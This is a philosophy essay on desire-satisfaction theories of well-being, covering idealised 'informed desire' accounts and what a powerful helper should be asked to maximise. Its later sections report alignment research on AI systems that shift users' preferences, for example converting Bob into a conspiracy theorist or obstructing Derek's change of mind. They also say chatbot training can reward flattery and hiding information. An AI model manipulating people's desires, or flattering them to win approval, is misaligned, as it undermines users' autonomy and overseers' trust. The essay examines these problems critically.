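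A desire theorist can add that Ana may still refuse for the sake of her novel, much as the father gave up his life for his sons' education.

But it was obvious what the father gave up. If Ana turns down the operation and goes on looking for readers, the theory implies that she is giving up 22 points, which is more than her friendships, her novel and her moods are worth to her combined. It is very odd to call this a sacrifice. She doesn't seem to be passing up something good for the sake of her book when she refuses an operation that would stop her wanting people to read it.

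## Desires under full information

Like everyone, Ana wants many things she knows little about, and she might want different things if she understood them better. So the most common way to repair the desire theory is to replace a person's actual desires with her idealised desires, the ones she would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly.

The full-information requirement was originally meant to handle ordinary mistakes. In one of Heathwood's examples, he badly wants a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently become severely allergic to cherries. Counting only intrinsic desires doesn't exclude this one, since he wants to eat the pie for its own sake. But if he knew what it would do to him, he probably wouldn't want it. Perhaps nobody who understood the wire or the desire machine would want those either.

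### From a perfect forecast to an adviser

Sidgwick noticed that the things we want most are often "Dead Sea apples", which we stop wanting as soon as we have them, so he considered what a person would want given a perfect forecast. He also worried that some conduct changes people's desires for the worse, so that a man might live as a contented pig until he dies. To avoid counting such a life as good, he wrote in *The Methods of Ethics*, one would have to say that a man's good on the whole is what he would want *now* if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do. On this version, Ana would use her present desires to judge an operation that would change them.

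Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life, which makes his version an informed relative of Parfit's global one.

In 1979, Brandt proposed testing a desire by whether it would survive vivid reflection on logic and the available facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Don Loeb later objected that if only the science of a person's own day counts, what is good for her depends on what scientists happen to have discovered. On that view, there would have been nothing wrong with a Roman's desire for wine sweetened with lead until someone discovered that lead is poisonous.

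James Griffin pointed out a different problem. If he fully appreciated everything he could have, he might want caviar. But he hasn't acquired the taste, and "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now". Suppose the informed Griffin would have a desire of strength 6 for caviar, while the actual Griffin has a desire of strength 3 not to eat it. A theory that counts what he would want if informed gives the caviar a value of +6 for the actual Griffin, even though he dislikes it and only the informed Griffin might benefit from it.

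Railton's solution, in *Moral Realism* (1986), was to turn the informed self into an adviser. He imagines a person A and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination, and flawless reasoning about means. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual situation. Griffin's adviser, for example, would know about his untrained palate and could recommend olives.

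Railton had another reason for this design. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes the adviser as a way to avoid the conditional fallacy, which is roughly the mistake of defining something by what would happen in conditions that would themselves change it. For example, A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has it all, but he may well want A to learn more.

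Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want him to drink clear liquids, even knowing how distasteful Lonnie will find them.

### Would an informed person want the wire?

Suppose Ana-Plus, Ana's adviser, has to say whether Ana should have the wire that would make her feel good but make her lose all her friends. If Ana-Plus learns only the facts about the wire and keeps Ana's desires, she will presumably say no, because Ana's desire for her friends has strength 8 and her desire to feel good has strength 5.

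But Sidgwick meant his forecast to be emotional as well as intellectual, and A+ is supposed to have vivid knowledge. Ana-Plus may not know vividly what the wire is like until she has felt it, and feeling it may make her crave it. Suppose that an hour with the wire raises her desire for the feeling from 5 to 30, and that the craving fades over the following year. She will recommend the wire if she tries it after a year with her friends, but she will recommend the friends if she tries the wire first and then spends the year with them. Her advice depends on the order in which she has the same experiences, even if she remembers them all perfectly.

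Railton hoped that we could work out what A+ would want by adding one piece of knowledge at a time, much as we can say how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned about the milk. He admitted that this works only if the order in which the knowledge is added doesn't affect the final result, which he called "a big 'if'". He also compared giving someone the knowledge she needs to judge her interests to using a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures, since the knowledge may change her psychology.

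Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a test that suggests a solution. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. We can do this without any view about which flavour should win. Similarly, we could let Ana-Plus's craving fade before asking for her advice.

There is a principled reason to exclude the craving, treating it like toothpaste and not like part of the flavour. For Sobel, the information is meant to give a person an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. The dopamine experiments suggest that someone can come to want a stimulus more without liking it more. Ana-Plus would learn nothing about the feeling from a craving of that kind.

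This doesn't help if the feeling itself would appeal, with strength 30, to anyone who had felt it. Ana-Plus would then want it because she understood it, and waiting until the appeal faded would make her less well informed. The idealised theory would imply, as the simple total does, that Ana should have the wire.

Anton Tupa argued in 2006 that someone can judge a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Ana-Plus could then avoid the wire altogether. This is sensible for heroin, which people have good reason to refuse without trying. But someone who had never heard music probably couldn't learn from a description how much she would want it. And if we let Ana-Plus sample music but not the wire, we may be choosing the experiences that lead to the answer we want.

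Experience does not guarantee stable desires either. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus knew well what the stimulation was like, yet she begged people to limit her access to it and soon demanded it back. It is hard to think of a fact she was missing on either occasion.

### Too many lives for one adviser

An adviser who ranks whole lives has to understand all of them, not only the life with the wire. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the approach "unworkable". Suppose Ana could become a novelist, a soldier or a nun. Ana-Plus could live the three lives one after another and remember them all, but her memories of the earlier lives would keep her from experiencing the later ones as Ana would. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses can't learn from another one what it would be like for a person who had never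 kissed anyone.

She could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But her judgements in the different lives may conflict. For example, she may love the convent as a nun and despise it as a soldier. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, lists possible replies to this difficulty. She might combine the judgements, but nobody has specified how, and the result would depend on the method.

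*Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin, 1995) summarises a related argument that Connie Rosati made in 1995. Someone who decides whether to spend her life caring about other people's feelings or ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change her tastes. A normal person already has to be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so adaptable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

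Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Gerald Beaulieu, another critic of Rosati, argues that a good enough memory would let one person appreciate very different points of view. That may be true, but the adviser would still need some way to decide which point of view to use when she compares the lives. David Velleman had already raised a similar difficulty in 1988. Nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter Ana's mind to make her fully informed. We could do this in many ways, which might leave her with different desires.

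A desire theorist could accept that some lives have no definite ranking. Railton allowed that A+ might find several alternatives equally appealing, and one reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism* compares the problem to baldness, since we can tell that some men are bald without being able to classify every man. This is a good reply if the unclear cases are rare. But they are likely to include the choices that change a person most, such as whether to enter a convent, and she needs advice most on those choices.

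Norlin suggests a more modest account, based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was *capable* of knowing. Rosati's objections don't apply, because this account doesn't require anyone to take in every possible life. But if Ana can't find out what a nun's life would be like for her, she has to judge it with much the same desires and the same ignorance as before.

### What the adviser wants

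Rosati also argues that even an adviser who understood everything might not want what is good for Ana, because the adviser may care about things that Ana doesn't. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and may then want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, this advice may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

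Rosati also objects that people's ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that these ideals are part of a person's motivations, so an adviser can take them into account. This reply works for a person who wants to become more empathetic, but not for one who is happy as she is.

Worse, the adviser might despise Ana. Heathwood notes that Griffin's adviser might find Griffin's ignorance pathetic and think, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". Sobel raised the same possibility in 1994. Gwern dismisses it as an obvious case of treating an ideal judge as if it were human. But the adviser is supposed to be Ana with more knowledge, and if the adviser didn't have a human psychology, it would be unclear why her wishes mattered to Ana.

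Railton's wording helps a little, because A+ considers what to want if he were in A's place, and people usually wish themselves well. But Railton conceded that A+ might be unable to set aside the desires of his improved state, and if he is proud, he might rather die than be Griffin again.

Richard Arneson stipulated that the adviser's sole aim is to advance the well-being of the person she advises. Heathwood objects that this is circular, because it defines what is good for Ana as what an adviser who wanted what was good for Ana would want for her. We could avoid the circle if the adviser instead wants Ana to get whatever Ana will want at the time. But then Ana's actual desires determine what is good for her, and the adviser only predicts them.

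An adviser can also care too much about other people. The father who gave his life to pay for his sons' education already knew what each choice would bring, so his informed self would want him to do it. Sobel notes that, for this reason, such theories usually count only some of a person's informed desires, but that specifying which has proved difficult. John Stuart Mill, whose test of competent judges inspired many of these theories, asked what people who knew both options would prefer apart from any moral considerations. That might exclude the father's sense of duty, but not obviously his love for his sons.

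Information needn't remove strange desires either. Rawls's grass counter could learn everything about grass, and about all the other ways he could spend his time, and still want to count it. Full information helps more with the woman whose family taught her that decent women don't read. Her adviser would know that this is false, would know what reading is like, and would quite likely want her to learn. But the desire machine doesn't change what Ana knows. Her informed self would refuse the operation beforehand and refuse to have it reversed afterwards. Sobel calls this kind of problem "too many voices", because it isn't clear which of a person's selves we should idealise.

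Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton can't explain why the adviser wants anything for its own sake. David is miserable abroad and wants to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. His adviser would presumably want him to go to the festival. If this is because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If it is because the adviser has come to love music, it isn't clear why David should care. If neither explains it, we seem to be assuming that music is good for David.

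This is a more serious problem for Railton, who wanted an objective foundation for value, than for a desire theorist, who accepts that David's good depends on his mind. And if David, as he is now, would hate the festival, his adviser would know that, just as Griffin's adviser would know about the caviar.

### Is there any reason to idealise?

David Enoch argued in 2005 that a desire theory has no good reason to idealise desires. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch made it three o'clock by showing three, its reading couldn't be wrong and there would be nothing to improve. Likewise, if things are good for Ana because she wants them, it is hard to see why her desires need correcting. If we correct them to get more plausible answers, we seem to be relying on some other idea of what is good for her.

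Sobel replies that full information is meant to correct our view of the facts about the options, not about what is good. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't realise that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants only the marriage she imagines, not the one she would really have. If a person's desires determine her good, it is reasonable to give authority to her desires for things as they are.

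Enoch also claims that idealising abandons the idea that a person's good must not be alien to her. Sobel answers that if someone would love butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, it suits her even before she tries it. People don't avoid asking locals about restaurants for fear that the advice will give them alien desires.

This is a good answer to Enoch's challenge, though he has continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But it supports some kinds of idealising better than others. Correcting the woman's false picture of the marriage doesn't change her other desires, whereas giving her new emotional capacities, or memories of a thousand other lives, may produce desires that have little to do with her. Sobel's defence and his 1994 attack are both convincing, and they are compatible. He still thinks informed-desire accounts are the most plausible ones available, and claims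 only to have answered one objection to them.

Dorsey argued in 2017 that both sides had overlooked how different the roles of idealising can be. He thinks that subjectivism, the view that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, does require idealising those attitudes, but not in the way most of its defenders suppose. His own theory, which relies on what a person coherently judges to be good for her, suggests one alternative, which is to make her judgements consistent. This may bring out what she already cares about, whereas new experiences may change it.

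### Keeping actual desires

Heathwood thinks the theory didn't need this repair. Suppose his thirsty man, who doesn't know that the river is polluted, also wants not to be sick and wants to go on a hike the next day. The strengths of his desires are shown below.

| What he wants | Strength | He drinks | He doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| To quench his thirst | 4 | +4 | −4 |
| Not to be sick | 5 | −5 | +5 |
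| To go on the hike | 3 | −3 | +3 |
| **Total** | | **−4** | **+4** |

The man's actual desires already imply that drinking is bad for him all things considered. Heathwood argues that quenching his thirst is still good *in itself* by comparing the two lives up to a few minutes after the drink, before the man gets sick. In one he has a parched throat and longs for water, and in the other he doesn't. The second stretch of life is clearly better for him, so it would be a mistake to give the satisfied desire no value.

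Heathwood says the same about someone who wants to avoid the dentist's drill. Years of toothache would normally outweigh an afternoon without drilling. But if he were going to die just after the appointment whatever he did, he would be better off spending his last minutes on something else.

This also deals with many of the cases that seem to favour idealising. The concurrence requirement excludes Sidgwick's Dead Sea apples, since a person no longer wants them once she has them. The woman who marries her sweetheart will have years of frustrated desires. Sobel points out that someone who has no desire for pineapple might still benefit from eating it because he would love the taste. But if he would love it, he will have an actual desire for the taste while he is eating. Griffin won't want the taste of caviar, so eating it will do him no good.

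Another advantage of Heathwood's approach is that it doesn't depend on what people would want after an education no one could have. Even if the allergic man would still want the pie knowing all the facts, eating it would be bad for him because it would frustrate his other desires. The approach won't rule out the desire machine, or the wire if Ana really comes to want the feeling with strength 30. But idealising didn't reliably rule them out either, and it made the verdict on the wire depend on when Ana-Plus tried it.

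Information still matters a great deal when a person is choosing. If Heathwood is right, how well each option would satisfy Ana's actual desires over the rest of her life doesn't depend on what she now thinks. So she could be wrong about it, and that gives her a good reason to become better informed, as in Enoch's example of the watch. Her informed preferences are usually better evidence of what would be good for her than her uninformed ones, but they can still mislead her, as they would if she had just tried the wire.

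## What to ask an optimiser to maximise

Suppose Ana has a helper far more capable than she is. The helper can find readers for her novel, build her an experience machine or operate on her brain, and will do what she asks as thoroughly as possible. If the desire theory is true, she should apparently ask the helper to maximise the satisfaction of her desires. But that could mean either satisfying whatever desires she will have or bringing about what she wants now. The difference matters a great deal because the helper can change what she wants. It would hardly matter with an ordinary friend, who can't do much to change her desires.

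### Satisfaction and its objects

*Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg, 1996) discusses a similar ambiguity in preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Österberg defends the satisfaction version, on which it is valuable that people get what they prefer, while Rabinowicz defends the object version, on which the things they prefer are themselves valuable.

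Suppose people want the rain forests to survive for the forests' own sake. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) quote Rabinowicz's view that the forests' survival could then be valuable even in a situation where nobody cared about it. Van Roojen (1996) explains that Rabinowicz's object version and the satisfaction version disagree about any situation in which people's preferences would be different. The satisfaction version recommends giving people what they would want in that situation, while the object version recommends what they actually want. So if a helper made everyone indifferent to the forests and then cut them down, only the object version would have to count their destruction as a loss.

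Rabinowicz and Österberg connect the two versions with two attitudes towards other people. A spectator wishes you well without necessarily wanting what you want, whereas a participant identifies with you and adopts your preferences. A spectator might be delighted by an operation that made Ana glad to have no readers, but a participant would want people to read her book, which the operation wouldn't achieve. McNaughton and Garrard doubt that the spectator's attitude leads to the satisfaction version, because a detached and benevolent person could hold any view about what makes a life go well. That seems right, but the participant's attitude is still a good description of what many people hope for in a helper.

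The object version is much less plausible as a theory of well-being. McNaughton and Garrard argue that it isn't a theory of welfare, because it implies that a world without preferences could be valuable.

Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, defends an object view that avoids this problem. He argues that if Ronnie wants to dance, dancing itself is good for him, rather than the combination of dancing and wanting to dance, which Ronnie may not care about at all. Ronnie's desire only explains why dancing is good for him. Van Weelden allows a desire theorist to add that Ronnie must still have the desire when he dances. He also grants that his argument doesn't require the two views ever to disagree about how well off a person is.

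So Van Weelden's object view doesn't protect Ana from the desire machine. Once she wants nobody to read her book, having no readers is good for her on his view too. The unread book counts as a loss only if we judge by the desires she has now.

But Ana doesn't have to tell her helper to maximise well-being as her theory defines it. Philosophers distinguish a standard of rightness from a procedure for making decisions, and in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing the two when designing AI systems. Ana could accept that well-being consists in satisfying the desires one has at the time, and still ask her helper to go by the desires she has now.

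### Five options

The table gives three totals for each of five things the helper might do. The first uses the desires Ana will have afterwards, and the second uses the desires she has now. The third, the antifrustrationist total, counts only frustrations among the desires she will have afterwards.

| Option | Desires she will then have | Present desires | Frustrations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | −3 | −3 | −11 |
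| Help in finding readers | +9 | +9 | −5 |
| Experience machine | −9 | −9 | −14 |
| Wire that raises her desire for the feeling to 30 | +16 | −9 | −14 |
| Desire machine | +19 | −3 | 0 |

These figures assume that Ana has only three desires, that facts count whether or not she knows them, and that her present desires don't depend on her continuing to have them. With the wire, she loses all her friends, and the stronger desire it gives her is a genuine attraction. Finding readers doesn't improve her mood. After the desire machine, she keeps her friends and still feels low, but is glad of it.

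If Ana asks for as much satisfaction as possible, the helper should put her through the desire machine, and the wire is the next best option. If she asks for as little frustration as possible, using the desire machine and removing all her desires are tied for best. Finding readers is the best option only if she asks the helper to satisfy her present desires.

The helper might be able to find her readers and also lift her mood. Her total would then be +19 by her present desires, and she would have no frustrations left, so the desire machine would lose its advantage. But a helper told to maximise satisfaction could still raise the total to +38 by doubling the strength of all three desires. However much the world improves, this instruction always gives the helper a reason to strengthen her desires for things she already has.

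Ana's present desires give the helper no reason for or against putting her through the desire machine, since it scores −3, the same as her ordinary life. But on the desire account of pleasure, the machine would make her feel good, so its total in the second column would be 8 − 6 + 5 = +7. This is still worse than finding readers, but much better than leaving her alone. So a present desire to feel good can be a reason to change her other desires.

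### What present desires freeze

A fixed list of present desires would serve a ten-year-old very badly, because her helper would spend the next seventy years getting her what she wanted at ten. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar point about whole populations, arguing that AI systems strongly aligned with people's past preferences will fit their circumstances less and less well as values and conditions change.

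Forrester worried that present desires count against almost any change in what a person wants, because someone who wants coffee now will usually drink less of it if she stops wanting it. A powerful helper removes this particular worry by supplying the coffee anyway. But then the coffee drinker keeps getting coffee she no longer wants, like the man who has to listen to rock at his fiftieth birthday party.

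It helps to leave out desires that Ana wants satisfied only if she still has them, which probably include her desire for coffee. It also helps to consult her desires again before each decision. The helper then decides whether to operate by the desires she has before the operation, so it gains nothing by making her easier to please. If she later stops liking coffee or learns to love opera, the helper serves her new tastes from then on.

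This instruction is better, but an optimiser that follows it thoroughly can still go wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example of Parfit's about a man called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that maximised his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. He could give it up if the assistant consulted him again, but an assistant that foresaw this, and was planning by his original desires, would have a reason to make it hard for him to change his mind. So Derek also needs to ask the assistant never to obstruct his later decisions for the sake of his earlier ones.

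Education is a further difficulty. A girl with no interest in reading may be grateful all her life to a teacher who made her learn. Her present desires give a helper little reason to teach her, except that reading would help her get other things she wants. The desires she would have afterwards give a very good reason, but the desires one has after the desire machine give an equally good reason for using the machine.

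### Systems that influence what people want

AI researchers face this question because they train systems to do what people prefer, and those systems can change people's preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in a 2007 essay that happiness alone is the wrong goal. He said he wouldn't take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, because he wanted the discovery as well. In 2004 he had proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. This is an idealised desire theory for a whole species, so it has the same difficulties about what an informed self would want. Carroll and colleagues add that acting on ideal preferences can still move people's actual preferences away from those ideals, as happens to Derek.

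Carroll and colleagues model the general problem mathematically. At each step, the system's action may affect both the world and the person's state of mind. Her state of mind determines a reward function, which gives a number for how good she considers what happens. The designers have to decide which reward function counts at each step: her current one, her initial one, her final one, or some other.

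In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see any, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure is then worth +100. After three exposures his total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. A system that maximises the total of how much Bob approves of each step at the time will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

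They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which a single, irreversible change of preferences is possible. If a person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system with a long enough horizon will make the change. Suppose the desire machine gives Ana 19 points a day, and the helper can give her at most 9 without it. The operation gains her 10 points a day, so even if she lost 3,650 points at the start, she would make up the loss in a year.

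The quantity that leads to Bob's conversion is very close to Hare's rule, which counts what people want at each time for that time. That rule seemed the best way to measure how well a changing life has gone. But a measure that works well when desires change for ordinary reasons may work very badly as a goal for a helper that can choose the changes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is far too cautious. Judging everything by a person's final preferences is even worse than judging each moment by the preferences she has at that moment, because it ignores her earlier preferences. The researchers think the usual way of training chatbots resembles judging by final preferences. People compare answers after reading them, so a chatbot may be rewarded for flattery or hiding information if that wins them over. Planning only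 one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a system that does so may choose clickbait for the immediate click without accounting for the user's later loss of trust.

The examples are deliberately simple, and in them the designers already know exactly how people's preferences work and change. This makes the conclusion stronger in one way, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

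In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to the chatbot made even people who had originally asked for a human more likely to choose AI.

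About two thirds of the participants had chosen AI to begin with, so the gap may be due more to the strangers, who seem to have made people keener to talk to strangers. Clearer evidence of a shift towards AI comes from a 28-day trial of 981 people that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI. Daily conversations with ChatGPT moved people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

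This needn't be manipulation. In the short experiments, people found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, which is a good reason to want it more. But people can also come to want something more even if it does them no more good, and training a system on their choices would reward it equally in both cases.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shifts people's wishes in commercially or politically useful directions and then appears to serve them. Training on first impressions may cause a milder version of this problem. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, which is when AI that seeks a relationship with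 the user is most appealing. The study found that adjusting a model's internal activity could produce versions that people grew to like over time. This is encouraging, but people might also grow to like a system because it had changed them to suit it.

### Asking permission

One safeguard is to require consent before changing what someone wants. The consent has to come first, because everyone who has been through the desire machine is glad of it afterwards. But a helper who can change Ana's desires can probably also change her answer, and if the helper is maximising her later satisfaction, persuading her to agree serves that goal. Her consent is therefore a real safeguard only if the helper gains nothing when she says yes.

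It can also be unclear whose permission counts. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and order her some fast food. If the assistant obeys, her first request was pointless, but if it refuses, it lets her past self overrule her. Most of us would let her have the fast food, though we might feel differently if she had asked a friend to keep her away from heroin.

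Ana might agree to the desire machine sincerely and with good information, because she is tired of being disappointed. Someone who accepts the desire theory has little reason to stop her. It seems most objectionable for a helper to use the machine on people without their asking, or to arrange the disappointments that lead them to ask.

### Desires about one's own desires

Suppose Ana already wants, with strength 4, that nobody rewrite her desires to fit the world. Her ordinary life is then worth −3 + 4 = +1 by her present desires, and the desire machine is worth −3 − 4 = −7. This breaks the tie in favour of leaving her alone.

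However, the wish protects her only if the helper goes by her present desires. If the helper maximises the satisfaction of the desires she will have, the surgeon can reverse this wish along with the others, so that she is delighted that her desires were changed. The desire machine is then worth 19 + 4 = +23, so her objection has made the operation more attractive.

Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions don't evaluate changes from one reward function to another. They suggest allowing reward functions to do so, which would let people be selective about how their desires change. This matters because hardly anyone wants her desires to stay exactly as they are. Ana might welcome changes that come from reading, argument or falling in love, and reject those that come from surgery or from a helper's attempts to make her easier to satisfy.

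These wishes deserve a lot of weight, but they are desires too, and other people can shape them. The woman whose family taught her that decent women don't read may also want never to become someone who wants to read. A helper who respects this wish will leave in place the desires her family taught her.

### Limits on influence

Designers could limit how much a system may change people's desires, instead of relying on what people say about them. Carroll and colleagues consider a rule under which a person's preferences must develop as they would have if the system had done nothing. The rule excludes the desire machine and the wire. It probably also excludes finding readers for an author, since once she has them she may want to write another book, meet them or give up her job.

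They also propose allowing only plans that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This permits good influence if all her possible selves would approve. But one of Ana's possible selves has been through the desire machine and wants friends, no readers and a low mood. By those desires, Ana's ordinary life is worth +19, and finding her readers would reduce that to 8 − 6 + 5 = +7. The helper therefore can't find her any readers, because a self she will never become would object. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings doing nothing may be the only plan that passes.

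Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this is too conservative. They argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should govern the influence rather than try to eliminate it. They propose that the system try to improve a person's well-being within several constraints. It mustn't create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, sense of who she is and values. She also mustn't be too dissatisfied at the end with how things went, judging by the preferences she has then.

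The desire machine passes both tests. After the operation, Ana's desires fit together perfectly and she wouldn't want to change any of them. So the protection has to come from a further constraint that Kanwal and Tran propose, a cap on how far the system may influence someone at each step and in total. A cap would stop the operation, but it limits the size of a change regardless of whether the change is good. Learning to read may alter what a girl wants far more than a year of advertising does, so a cap low enough to prevent the worst manipulation could also prevent a good education.

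Their proposal also leaves the original question open, since the system must estimate the person's well-being to improve it. Kanwal and Tran include both her satisfied preferences and objective aspects of flourishing in this estimate. The constraints reduce the damage from a mistake about well-being, but they don't define well-being.

### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the target at all. They accept that maximising a measure of someone's preferences can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where she knows how to trade quality against cost. They suggest that a system that helps with her whole life over many years should instead aim to be a good assistant, by standards society would have to work out. A good assistant is uncertain about what she wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to hard choices, and lets her values grow through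 exploration and reflection without manipulating them. It also refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

One could object that this only restates the problem, because we still need to know which changes in her values are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim a definitive answer, but people often recognise good help without a theory of it. Carroll and colleagues also draw some hope from this, since when our friends' preferences are changing, we manage to help them in ways that both sides find acceptable.

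Ana has another reason not to ask for the maximum, which is that she might be wrong about the desire theory. Let *p* be her confidence that the desires she will have afterwards are the right ones to count, and suppose that otherwise her present desires are. Finding readers is worth +9 either way. The desire machine is worth

19*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 22*p* − 3

on average, which is more than 9 only if *p* is above 12/22, or about 55%. The wire is worth 25*p* − 9, so she would need to be more than 72% confident before preferring it to readers. And if she chooses readers and later concludes that the machine would have been better, she can still ask for it. If she chooses the machine, she will never want to go back.

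So she should probably ask the helper to bring about what she now wants in the world, to tell her beforehand when a plan is likely to change what she wants, and to leave it to her to revise the request. If the desire theory is true, she may end up with less well-being this way, since finding readers gives her ten points less than the desire machine would. She can reasonably accept that, because she wants people to read her novel and has never particularly wanted a high total.

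The request serves some people badly. Someone so depressed that she wants nothing, not even to recover, gives her helper no desire to act on. If she had made the request while she was well, she could have asked the helper to treat her without waiting for her agreement. But then the helper would be overruling her present self for the sake of her past self, which is what Alice complained about.
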